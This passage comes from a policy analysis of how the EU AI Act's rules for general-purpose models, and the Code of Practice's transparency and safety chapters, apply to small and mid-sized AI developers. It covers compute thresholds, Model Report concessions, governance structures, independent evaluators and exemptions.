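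The threshold is relative because the same amount of new data takes more compute to process in a larger model. A company modifying a model can use this threshold only if it knows or can estimate how much compute the original took. Otherwise, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, about 3.3×10^22. For the lab's smaller model, this is 60 times lower than the threshold based on actual compute, so a company without the information faces a much stricter test.

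The Model Documentation Form does not solve this problem, because its entry for training compute is not shared with downstream providers. A modifier could ask for the figure under the Code's 14-day rule, arguing that it needs it to work out its own obligations. If the model is open, the modifier can often estimate training compute from the published number of parameters and amount of training data.

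The same one-third test applies to companies that modify systemic-risk models, but exceeding the threshold brings heavier duties. For the lab's model of 2×10^26 FLOP, the threshold is about 6.7×10^25. A company that uses more compute than this for its modification becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model and has to notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties. If it cannot determine or estimate the original compute, its threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24. Under the guidelines, the company's documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification, but the guidelines set no similar limit on evaluating the model or reducing its risks.

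Few small companies could pay for a modification of that size, and the Commission expects few modifications of any kind to meet the threshold for now. The threshold's weakness is that anyone can remove the safety training from an open-weight model with far less compute, which may make the model much more dangerous. Because the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could still treat whoever does this as a provider, but a small company reading the guidelines would not expect it to.

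### Small companies' views and the evidence so far

ACT, a trade association for small technology companies, welcomed the Omnibus but listed "No parallel relief for GPAI obligations" among its disappointments. It objected that members who build on or with large models had not received the extra time the Omnibus gave to high-risk systems. It also pointed out that a later deadline does not make compliance cheaper, and wanted more templates and practical tools.

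The complaint about models is partly justified for the few small companies that train their own. Most companies that build on someone else's model are not providers under the one-third test, so lighter duties in Chapter V would do little for them and might deprive them of information they need from their suppliers. ACT has a better case on practical tools. Providers of general-purpose models already have a form and a template, but Blankvoort and colleagues found the template loose enough that providers filled it in quite differently. Even the carefully prepared summary for SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, left out a field and put its contents in the next one.

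Published summaries suggest that small organisations can manage this duty. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries and found four, all for small or open models: SmolLM3, the Swiss Apertus family, the Polish model Bielik and an image model from Bria AI. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Apertus scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness on their scale. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article for the website Tech Policy Press, the researchers argued that well-funded labs should be able to do the same.

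Timing explains part of the difference. According to Maynard's *EU AI Act training transparency*, older models had a later deadline, so early filers were mostly developers with new models or with a reputation for openness to protect. By December 2026 the large companies had mostly filed too. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running assessment by a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had by then found 80 summaries and 46 models still without one. Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France had the best grades, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly got a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

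Good grades may reflect simple training data as much as effort. Bria uses only licensed material, for which the template requires little information, and the Swiss AI Initiative (2026) describes the text used to train Apertus 1.5 as public datasets. A small workforce does not guarantee a good summary either. DeepSeek, which may be an SME, got a D+ on both measures.

There is no sign yet that the shorter domain list has helped anyone. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) reports that by 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the lab had found 39 summaries from companies large and small, and none of the providers had named the specific websites it crawled. An SME gains nothing from being allowed a shorter list while its larger competitors publish none.

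## What the Safety and Security chapter relaxes for small providers

The example lab has to sign the Safety and Security chapter to rely on the Code for the model it trained with 2×10^26 FLOP. Five provisions of that chapter give some relief to SMEs and SMCs alike, so a company with 700 staff gets the same concessions as one with seven.

Recital (h) sets out the general aim. In it, Samwald and colleagues, the independent experts who chaired the drafting, accept that simpler ways for SMEs and SMCs to comply "should be possible as proportionate", because providers differ in size and capacity. They give the example of exempting these companies from some reporting commitments, which the companies could still choose to follow.

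All ten of the chapter's commitments apply to small signatories. The only concessions in the measures are a shorter report, a smaller governance structure and an invitation to ask for help.

| Provision | Ordinary duty | SMEs and SMCs |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment 7: Model Report | Report to the AI Office on the model, its risks and its safeguards | May give less detail, as far as size and capacity constraints make this necessary |
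| Measure 8.1: oversight | A board committee or independent body oversees risk management | One board member may have primary responsibility |
| Measure 8.1: support and monitoring | An executive who does not also run research or products, such as a chief risk officer | At least one executive has this task |
| Measure 8.1: assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit function and outside assurance as appropriate | The board periodically assesses the risk processes itself |
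| Measure 3.5: monitoring after release | Give enough independent evaluators free access to the model | Same duty, but may contact the AI Office, which "may provide support or resources" |
| Appendix 3.5: outside evaluation | Have qualified independent evaluators test the model | Same duty, with the same possibility of support |

("Board" here means what the chapter calls the management body in its supervisory function.)

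A small company would have a weak argument that recital (h) itself exempts it from a report. The recital does not name any report that a company may skip, and its wording implies that someone other than the company would have to grant the exemption. The AI Office might do so through guidance, since recital (i) requires signatories to interpret the chapter in line with that guidance. Even then, the exemption could hardly cover reports of serious incidents, because recital (h) relies on Article 56(5) of the Act, which the drafters cite as a legal basis for the Framework and the Model Report but not for incident reports. Without an exemption from the Office, a company that signed the chapter and sent no Model Report would break Commitment 7.

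### Less detail in the Model Report

In the Model Report, the lab must describe how it built the model and expects people to use it, justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must include all the evaluation results that help to explain those risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also describe its safeguards and their limits, and outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

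A small signatory may go into less detail on these items, but it has to cover all of them. It could probably shorten its account of the training method or summarise how it scored a test. Leaving out some of the test results would be harder to defend, because the report would then be missing content, not just detail. Selecting the samples takes little work, since a short script can do it.

The concession also lets a company cut detail only "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints", so SME status is not enough on its own. The lab has only 120 staff, and the few who understand its evaluations may be too busy running them to write them up in full. But it also has a balance sheet of €800 million, and the AI Office could reasonably ask why it cannot hire someone to do this when it could pay for such a large training run. A poorer lab with the same headcount would have a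 much better case for cutting detail.

The lab must still keep on file whatever it leaves out of the report. Measure 10.1 requires every signatory to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, the evaluations and the safety mitigations for at least ten years after release, and to provide them if the AI Office asks. The Office can also request more samples. The lab therefore has less to write, but it must do the same testing and nearly the same record-keeping.

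Article 56 of the Act ties documentation to risk and reporting to size, and the Safety and Security chapter treats the Model Report as both documentation and reporting. Recital (c) makes the amount of detail depend on the systemic risks, while Commitment 7 lets small companies give less. The chapter has no explicit rule for a lab whose model is risky enough to need a long report but whose staff can only manage a short one. The word "necessary" favours the longer report, as does recital (i), which requires signatories to interpret every commitment in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

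The timetable is the same for providers of every size. A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version on time. The interim version must explain why the company decided to go ahead, which is probably the hardest part to write. A signatory must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions that do not depend on size.

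### A smaller governance structure

Measure 8.1 requires signatories to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: overseeing the company's risk processes, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board that it is adequate. Companies may divide these responsibilities to suit their structure. The measure also describes one arrangement in detail, and a signatory that adopts it is presumed to have complied. The concessions for SMEs and SMCs are less demanding versions of that arrangement.

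The example lab could meet the description with very few people. One board member, rather than a committee, would oversee risk management, and one executive would support and monitor it. The lab would not need an internal audit department because the board would review the risk processes from time to time, for instance by approving the yearly assessment of the Framework. Only the responsibility for managing the risks has no reduced version for small companies. The executives who run research and product development must still manage the risks that their own work creates.

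These are the most useful concessions in the chapter. They depend only on size class, so a company does not have to show that it lacks money or staff, which it would have to do to shorten its Model Report. They are also specific enough for a founder to apply without legal advice on what "proportionate" means.

The wording on the monitoring executive is less clear. In an ordinary company, this person "must not also be responsible" for core business that may produce systemic risk, such as research and product development. For SMEs and SMCs, the next sentence provides that "there is at least one individual" in the executive team assigned to support and monitoring, but it does not specify whether that individual may also run research.

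The sentence for small companies probably replaces the whole ordinary rule, including the separation from product work. An ordinary company already needs only "at least one member" of its executive team for this role, so the special sentence would relax almost nothing for small companies if the separation still applied to them. The second draft also supports this reading. Its equivalent passage listed alternatives for SMEs and for other companies, and only the other companies had to follow the Three Lines model, a standard scheme that separates the people who take risks from those who monitor them and those who audit them.

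On the other hand, the sentence does not expressly waive the separation, although "must not" is unusually strict language for this chapter. Reading it to let the head of research monitor themselves also fits badly with *effet utile*, because this would achieve little. Measure 8.3 adds a softer safeguard for providers of every size, since one of its indicators of a healthy risk culture is that staff who assess systemic risk are sufficiently independent.

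The lab would be unwise to rely on the lenient reading. The presumption of compliance covers signatories that follow the described arrangement "as appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". The AI Office could well conclude that one person doing both jobs is not appropriate for a model trained with 20 times the threshold compute. With 120 staff, the lab can surely find a second executive. The concession makes more sense for a start-up of eight people, which might not be able to find one.

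### Support from the AI Office

Two provisions offer small companies help with outside evaluators. Neither reduces the underlying duty, which is fairly demanding.

Appendix 3.5 requires independent evaluators to test the model as part of the full risk assessment before release. A signatory can go without them if its model is no riskier than one already treated as safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The appendix's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A signatory that finds nobody must treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

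Measure 3.5 also requires the company to give evaluators free access after release. This access must cover the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning that some models write out) and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

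Giving access is easier for an open-weight developer, because publishing the weights counts. Anyone can download the example lab's released model and test it at their own expense. If the lab also has a version without safety training, it would still have to arrange access to that version.

Small companies "may contact the AI Office", which "may provide support or resources". This does not entitle them to help, and large companies can also contact the Office. The chapter does not specify what the support would be. A list of qualified evaluators would help a company that has never hired one, as would free computing time for the tests.

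It is not clear whether any small signatory has received such help. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentioned no support scheme for small companies. It described a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office and meant to make signatories apply the Code consistently. A small company could presumably raise its difficulties there. It could also have received help privately, since the chapter leaves this to direct contact between the company and the Office.

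The Office may have few staff to spare for this. In a July 2025 statement that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs backed a proposal to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff and complained that existing staff constantly had to meet urgent deadlines. Since August 2026, the Office has also had to handle enforcement.

Few companies can ask for these concessions. The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, plus xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Several are small, including Pleias and Bria AI, but they need this chapter only if they have a systemic-risk model. Mistral, which may still count as an SME until it closes its 2026 accounts, is the most likely to be both legally small and subject to the stricter duties. DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list, so they cannot claim the concessions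 as signatories.

### Duties that are the same at every size

The chapter makes no allowance for size in the work of finding, measuring and reducing risk. Like any other signatory, the example lab has to do the following:

- **Framework.** Write a state-of-the-art Framework and approve it no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model and two weeks before release. Give the AI Office access within five business days, and reassess the Framework at least every 12 months.
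- **Risk identification.** Consider four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Look for other systemic risks through a structured process.
- **Evaluation.** Test the model with methods that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Draw out its capabilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could.
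- **Acceptance criteria.** Define measurable risk tiers for each specified risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and apply a safety margin. Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable.
- **Mitigation.** Put in place safety measures that withstand deliberate attack, and protect unreleased weights against theft.

The evaluation standards would be demanding for a small team. The people who run the tests need relevant expertise, shown, for example, by a doctorate, recognised publications or three years of work in the field. They also need enough computing power, engineering support and time. Samwald and colleagues regard at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. A lab can hire outside evaluators for some of this work, but it must give them the same access and time.

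The security requirements show most clearly why the drafters did not adjust these duties to a provider's size. Every signatory must name the attackers it defends against, including outside groups without state backing. The glossary defines such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They would use the same skills and money against a small lab as against Google, and the stolen weights would be just as dangerous. A signatory may replace a listed security measure with one that suits its organisation better, provided it achieves the same objective.

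Because the lab plans to publish its weights, its security duties will end once the weights are available for download, but they apply until then. Its safety duties become harder to meet, because it has to choose mitigations with its release strategy in mind, and the chapter gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of what they must withstand. Once people have copies of the model, the lab can no longer block a dangerous user, which it could do if it offered the model only through its own servers.

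Deadlines for reporting serious incidents also ignore the size of the company. They run from the day the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, directly or indirectly:

| Incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
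| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The signatory then has to send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The initial report can leave out the root cause analysis, which makes a two-day deadline more realistic for a company without overnight staff, but the company still needs someone who notices incidents and knows where to report them.

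Measure 8.2 limits the governance concessions. The board must ensure that the people responsible for risk get staff, money, information and computing power "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models", and the measure has no variant for SMEs. The lab may put one board member in charge of oversight where Google needs a committee, but it cannot use its size to justify giving its risk team only a nominal budget.

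### How the drafts treated size

The Code went through three public drafts before the final version. Over 1,000 stakeholders, including small and medium-sized enterprises, contributed, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

The chairs promised concessions for small companies from the start, but initially offered few for systemic-risk models. In November 2024, *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed proportionality to the provider's size among its drafting principles and stated that simplified ways of compliance for SMEs and start-ups "will be provided where appropriate". The copyright part already exempted SMEs from two of its provisions. In the systemic-risk part, the chairs only asked readers whether and how the rules on who is responsible for risk should depend on the provider's size, whether the AI Office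 could help SMEs arrange independent assessments, and what kind of documentation template might reduce costs for smaller providers.

One recital in the first draft also gave a reason to ask more of some small companies. The chairs wrote that detailed risk assessment was particularly important where the provider "lacks relevant expertise". That would describe a new lab with a powerful model and no experience of testing one, yet in the same recital the chairs promised SMEs and start-ups simpler compliance. The passage remained in the second draft, but the final chapter's recital on risk-based proportionality no longer mentions expertise.

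The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), open for comment until 15 January 2025, was the most specific about size. It attached key performance indicators to many of the measures, and four of them had a numerical target for most companies and a target of zero for SMEs:

| Indicator in the second draft | Target for other providers | Target for SMEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of evaluations that other researchers can readily run | 25% | 0% |
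| Share of research hours spent on exploratory safety research | 10% | 0% |
| Number of parties given guidance on good evaluation practice | 10 | 0 |
| Number of new evaluation tools shared with at least five others | 3 | 0 |

Most of these indicators measured work a company did for others, which a small company could skip without testing its own model any less. The exception was exploratory research, which can reveal dangers in a company's own model. The chairs similarly separated testing from work for others in the text of the second draft, which encouraged SMEs to use existing evaluation methods while larger companies committed to improving them. Most indicators of testing quality applied to companies of every size. For example, 80% of the evaluations for the highest risk tier had to be state of the art.

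Some of the uniform targets scaled with the company. One set the engineering hours for drawing out a model's capabilities at 75% of the hours spent on the company's largest internal project unrelated to safety. A lab with small projects would therefore have had a small target, without any special rule for SMEs.

In their opening statement of March 2025, the chairs called the third draft the basis for the final drafting round. By July, the performance indicators and their separate targets for SMEs were gone. As in the Transparency chapter, this left less for the size rule in Article 56(5) to apply to. Recital (h)'s reference to exemptions from reporting may be left over from the earlier approach, in which a target of zero was in effect an exemption.

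Small companies lost some benefits along with the indicators. In the second draft, companies with significant in-house tools and experience committed to try to share their expertise with SMEs and newer providers. The final chapter only acknowledges, in a recital, that sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure has advantages. The second draft also included an optional outline for the Framework with suggested section headings, while the final chapter only lists what a Framework must contain. SMEs would also have had a target of zero hours for open-ended testing, which is now part of every signatory's evaluations.

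The final text is more generous in other ways. It extends the concessions to SMCs. This was probably a late addition, since the Commission adopted its definition of SMCs only in May 2025. The final text also lets small companies shorten the Model Report because of their size, while the second draft's measure on the report's level of detail referred only to risk. The governance concessions, which began as performance indicators, are now in the main text of Measure 8.1.

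One change of wording hurts the example lab and another helps it. The promise that simplified compliance "will be provided" became a statement that it "should be possible", which commits nobody to providing it. But the final chapter also uses the legal size classes to define which companies need relief, where the drafts had described them as having "fewer financial resources than those at the frontier of AI development". With €800 million, the lab still has less money than the largest developers and might have met the earlier description, but it would have had to discuss its finances. Now its headcount and turnover determine whether it qualifies, except where it wants to shorten the Model Report.

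### ACT's objection

The trade association ACT objected that the third draft lacked concrete tools for SMEs, and that objection is about half right when applied to the final chapter.

The governance concessions are specific enough that a small company can read Measure 8.1 and know how many people it needs and what each must do. The other concessions are vague. The chapter does not indicate how much shorter a small company's Model Report may be, includes no sample report, and leaves the AI Office to decide whether and how to help. The Transparency chapter, by contrast, gives every provider a form to fill in, although its duties are much lighter. A sample Model Report for an imaginary company of 100 people would probably help the example lab more than recital (h) does.

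Ready-made evaluations would be even more useful, but they are harder to supply because tests go out of date as models improve and published questions can leak into training data. The second draft partly addressed this by committing larger companies to share their tools, and the chairs could have kept that commitment without lowering any standard.

Tools are lacking because the chairs did not expect many small companies to need the chapter. Both early drafts assumed that there would be only a small number of systemic-risk models and providers. The chairs warned that if there were more, they might have to introduce a more detailed system of tiers focused on the riskiest models. In their July 2025 statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they put the number of providers at about 5 to 15. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few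 years.

As a remedy, they proposed limiting the stricter duties to the most advanced models. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption of systemic risk, and consider criteria other than computing power. They did not ask for further concessions to small companies. If the Commission followed their advice, a small lab would be exempt from the chapter if its model was well behind the frontier, but nearly all of the chapter's duties would still apply if the model was at the frontier.

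## Reductions that depend on the model's risk, whatever the provider's size

Under the Safety and Security chapter, providers whose models pose less risk already have to do less, and a company of any size can claim these reductions. To claim the most valuable ones, a provider has to show that its model is either no more dangerous or less capable than an existing model. These help a small company a good deal if its model is behind the frontier, but much less if it is at the frontier.

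In recital (c), Samwald and colleagues make the degree of scrutiny proportionate to the systemic risks at each point in a model's life, and add that signatories need not repeat an assessment that still fits the model. Under recital (a), signatories will often have to use state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A simple quiz on laboratory technique might be enough for a model that fails it completely, but it is unlikely to rule out any risk from the example lab's model, trained with 2×10^26 FLOP.

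Some measures apply the same idea by letting a signatory run light automated tests between full assessments, even if those tests fall short of the chapter's usual evaluation standards. A signatory can also give less detail about a minor incident than about a severe one.

### Similarly safe or safer models

Appendix 2 contains the most detailed reduction. It lets a signatory do less for a model that is about as safe as another model, which the chapter calls a safe reference model. The comparison covers one systemic risk at a time, so a model may qualify for the reduction on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk.

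The reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
- The signatory has sufficient visibility into its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The chapter assumes this for the signatory's own models. It assumes it for another company's model only if the signatory has everything it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the weights.
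- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model has to meet three conditions of its own:

- After identifying the model's risks, the signatory foresees no materially different scenario in which the harm could occur.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art. The signatory may disregard measurement error and small gains that add no material risk.
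- No known difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and there is no other reason to think the risk is materially higher.

If the signatory knows little about the reference model or its measurements are uncertain, it has to allow a wider safety margin. A model that meets the conditions frees its provider from four duties:

| Duty | When the provider is free of it |
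|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outsiders before release | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Updated Model Report every six months | If the model qualifies on every identified risk |
| Published summaries of the Model Report and Framework | Model Report: if the model qualifies. Framework: if all the provider's models qualify |

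The provider still needs a Framework, safeguards and incident reporting. It must also still submit a Model Report, in which it must now explain how both models meet their conditions.

It is less clear how much internal testing the provider can skip. Siméon Campos, founder of the non-profit SaferAI, takes a generous view in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. In his example, a developer trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) at the same time. Once the developer has shown that Opus is safe and given Sonnet and Haiku similar safeguards, it would have very little left to do for the two smaller models.

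Appendix 2 gives this view some support, because it mentions parts of the risk assessment that a signatory has "reduced" as well as parts it has skipped. However, the measures specify only the four exemptions above, and the benchmark condition refers to the ordinary rules on evaluation. A developer can probably reuse much of its analysis of how Opus could cause harm, but releasing Sonnet with only a few benchmark scores would be risky.

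Campos's example also shows that developers with a range of models benefit most, because they can assess the largest one fully and use it as the reference for the rest. The lab in the example has no earlier systemic-risk model, so it has to assess this one fully. If it later trains a weaker model above the threshold, it can use the first as the reference.

The signatory chooses the reference model and the benchmarks, and makes the comparison itself. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that providers decide what counts as safe or as a conclusive evaluation without having to disclose that they made these choices. This objection applies only partly to Appendix 2, because the signatory has to justify the comparison to the AI Office. Implementing rules published on EUR-Lex also allow the Office to demand access to the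 model and test it. But outsiders may never see the justification, since the signatory doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies.

### A small firm that builds on an open-weight model

Suppose a firm with 40 staff downloads the example lab's model and trains it further on legal documents, using 8×10^25 FLOP. This is more than a third of the original compute, so under the Commission's guidelines the firm becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model. The firm signs the Safety and Security chapter and wants to use the lab's model as its reference.

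If the lab has completed its own assessment and submitted its Model Report, the firm's main difficulty is visibility. The firm can use the weights to test what the model can do, but it cannot learn from them how the lab filtered its training data or what the lab's evaluators found. Without this information, the firm cannot rely on the chapter's assumption of visibility and must argue that what it knows is sufficient. Recital (e) encourages companies to share such information with firms that modify their models, but the chapter does not require the lab to hand over its Model Report.

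The firm then has to run the same benchmarks on both models. Having the weights makes this fairly easy. It should not simply compare its results with the lab's published scores. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* warns that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare across providers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

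Suppose the new model is no better at biology, hacking or acting autonomously, but is more persuasive in long conversations. If the extra training has not weakened its safeguards, it can qualify for three of the four risks that every signatory must consider, but not for harmful manipulation. The firm therefore needs outside evaluators for that risk and still has to update its Model Report every six months.

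The guidelines make the firm's argument harder, because the European Commission set the one-third threshold where it expects a modification to change a model's systemic risk significantly. The firm counts as a provider because of that expectation, so it has to show that its model is an exception.

In practice, a firm can't use this route if the original developer never sent a Model Report. DeepSeek and Moonshot have not signed the Code, so a firm that builds on one of their newer models will probably lack a usable reference model. Appendix 2 does not specify who must assess the reference model, so the firm could perhaps do it itself, but it would then have to fully assess another developer's model to avoid part of the assessment of its own.

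A smaller starting model can cause the same problem. Suppose the firm takes a model trained with 8×10^24 FLOP and adds 3×10^24. It becomes a provider because it has added more than a third of the original compute. The guidelines also count the compute behind any weights a developer starts from, which brings the total to 1.1×10^25 FLOP, just over the systemic-risk threshold. The original developer did not have to write a Model Report because its model was below the threshold. The chapter's glossary also defines "model" as one with systemic risk, so on a literal reading the smaller model could not be a reference. That would be odd, because comparison with a weaker reference is stricter.

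Models released before 10 July 2025 can serve as references without a Model Report, but they help a small firm only if its own model is weak. The firm could use Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, if it knew enough about it. Its new model would have to score no higher on the relevant benchmarks than this model, which is more than two years old. Most of the more capable models from that period are closed. The chairs' statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, named OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models in July 2025. OpenAI can use o3 as a reference because it has full visibility into the model, but a small firm almost certainly cannot.

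A reference model can also lose its status. Researchers might find, for example, that the lab's model gives much more help with dangerous pathogens than its tests suggested. The firm relying on it would then have six months to find another reference model or do everything it had skipped, including the outside evaluation.

The firm's other duties still apply during the six months. The glossary treats a reference model as a "similar model", and a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model is a reason to update the Model Report within a reasonable time. If the firm can no longer consider its model's risks acceptable, it has to restrict or withdraw the model, or make it safer, before carrying on. A firm that relies on another company's model should therefore set aside some money for evaluations it may still need.

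### The exemption from security duties

A provider does not have to meet Commitment 6, on security, if its model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Thieves would gain little by stealing such a model when they could download a more capable one.

This exemption is easier to claim than similarly safe status because the provider needs no inside knowledge of the open-weight model and does not have to show that anyone has assessed it. However, the provider's own model has to be inferior to the open-weight model, not just equal to it.

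The chapter does not specify which capabilities to compare. A model might write worse essays than the best open-weight model but find more software vulnerabilities. Because the chapter aims to reduce systemic risk, the AI Office could reasonably refuse to treat that model as inferior.

The exemption covers more models as open-weight models improve. Suppose the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by eight months. A company that finishes a frontier model in January then has to protect it under Commitment 6 only until about September, when a better open-weight model is released.

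The period could be even shorter for the example lab. The glossary requires individual versions of models to be compared, so an early version from the lab's training run is probably exempt while it is weaker than a model that is already public. Measure 6.2 also lets signatories introduce security measures in stages as a model's capabilities grow. The strict duties would start when the lab's model overtakes the best open-weight model and end when the lab publishes its weights. Publication would also exempt every model weaker than the lab's, including closed models from much larger companies.

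One objection is that the exemption applies even if the open-weight model is dangerous, so a developer that carelessly publishes such a model relieves its competitors of the duty to guard theirs. This result is uncomfortable, but guarding the weaker models would achieve little once the stronger one is public.

A stronger objection is that Commitment 6 also covers sabotage by insiders and tampering with training data, which a free download elsewhere does not prevent. An attacker who secretly alters a model that hospitals use can do harm even if a better model exists. Article 55 of the Act still requires adequate cybersecurity, so a provider that meets the exemption should not drop its defences.

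### Different ways to meet the same duty

A lab with a frontier model still has some choice in how it protects the model. Appendix 4 of the chapter pairs security objectives with specific measures, but Measure 6.2 lets a signatory use other measures that achieve the same objectives. The signatory has to justify each substitution in its Model Report.

For example, Appendix 4 calls for restricted access to data centres and regular inspections for unauthorised people and devices. A lab that rents its computers cannot inspect the cloud company's buildings, but it could rely on contract terms and independent audits. A firm whose staff all work from home could secure their laptops and accounts instead of installing the listed controls for an office network. These substitutions can save money, but the provider still has to stop the same attackers.

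Appendix 4 also calls for regular outside security reviews if a company's own expertise is inadequate. Small firms are more likely to lack that expertise, so this provision will probably cost them more.

The duty to use outside evaluators has a fallback for providers that search early but cannot appoint anyone qualified. The provider must promptly contact the evaluators it identifies and explain in the Model Report why it went ahead without one. It is unclear whether a lab can use the fallback if it finds a qualified evaluator but cannot afford the fee. The wording covers a failure to "appoint", which could include cases where the price is too high, but a lab with a balance sheet of €800 million would struggle to argue that price prevented an appointment.

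The fallback also helps the provider less as the risk grows, because the missing evaluation counts as extra uncertainty. That uncertainty may not matter if the provider's own tests show a wide margin of safety, but it could be enough to prevent release if they show that the model is close to a dangerous capability.

Small labs may need the fallback less as more evaluators enter the market. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission said that outside evaluation was still developing and its methods might be inconsistent, and that it would take this into account in enforcement. The AI Office has since held a workshop on what makes an evaluator qualified and independent, which is the subject of the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Clear criteria would help a small lab choose an evaluator, but would also make it harder for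 the lab to claim that none was available.

Companies can share some of the work, as recital (e) encourages. For example, signatories may work with other providers on forecasts of when their models will reach a higher risk tier. Literature reviews, expert interviews and data on past incidents can serve several models. A provider may also write a single Model Report for several models if it cannot explain its work on one without referring to another.

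A small lab that uses a shared test does not have to invent one, but it still has to run the test on its own model. It needs skilled staff to draw out the model's full capabilities, check the failures and interpret the scores. Another company's results cannot replace this work unless the models are closely comparable.

### Leaving the systemic-risk class

A provider gains most if it persuades the Commission, in its Article 52 notification, that its model does not belong in the stricter class. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers file these notifications through EU SEND, a secure platform.

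The provider bears the burden of proof. Its best argument is usually that the model is less capable than the most advanced models at the time. It should submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training is not finished, and the Commission strongly advises it to include details of the model's size, design, data and training methods. Its arguments must call the presumption "manifestly" into question, which is a demanding standard. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, which counts heavily against the example lab.

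Good safeguards do not take a model out of the systemic-risk class. In the Commission's view, a model that needs safeguards to be safe still poses systemic risks, and its provider has to keep assessing those risks. The provider can count the safeguards only towards its duties under Article 55.

If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, the provider can see the draft decision and respond. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 52* sets no deadline for a decision, and the duties apply in the meantime, so a small firm with a good case may still have to write a Framework and start testing. The chairs' request for a quick procedure therefore matters more to small firms than to Google, which would have a Framework anyway.

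Even after acceptance, the provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk on other grounds.

Article 52 also allows a provider to ask for reassessment, but only if the Commission designated its model under Article 52(4). The provider can ask once six months have passed since the designation, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

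The provider of a model that is in the class because of its training compute has no such express right. The example lab may have to notify the Commission before training begins, when it has only forecasts to offer. If its model disappoints, or is ordinary by 2028, Article 52 does not clearly let the lab argue its case again. The lab would still have a decent argument, because the Commission accepts that the level of the "most advanced" models rises over time. But the lab would depend on the Commission's willingness to listen, or on a higher threshold.

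It is unclear whether any provider has used either route successfully. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but not its decisions on providers' arguments, so the only public sign of an accepted argument might be a model's absence from the list.

### Small providers at the frontier and behind it

For a small company well behind the frontier, the Article 52 argument helps far more than anything in the Code. If it succeeds, the company no longer needs Appendix 2 or the security exemption. Those help mainly while the company waits for a decision, or if its model is too capable to leave the class but no more dangerous than one that another developer has already assessed. The security exemption is easier to use than Appendix 2, since a small company can compare its model with a public one without asking anyone for confidential information.

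The example lab can use very little of this if its model is as capable as its training compute suggests. An Article 52 argument would fail if the lab described the model's capabilities honestly. No weaker model can serve as its reference, and a comparable closed model would help only if the lab had access to the developer's information. Measure 6.2 is probably the most useful option, because it lets the lab choose security measures that suit a company of 120 people. The lab may also save time by using shared evaluation tools. Neither option lets it accept more risk than a large company could, and it still has to pay for a full assessment of its model.

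## How a small company comes to train a systemic-risk model, and what compliance costs it

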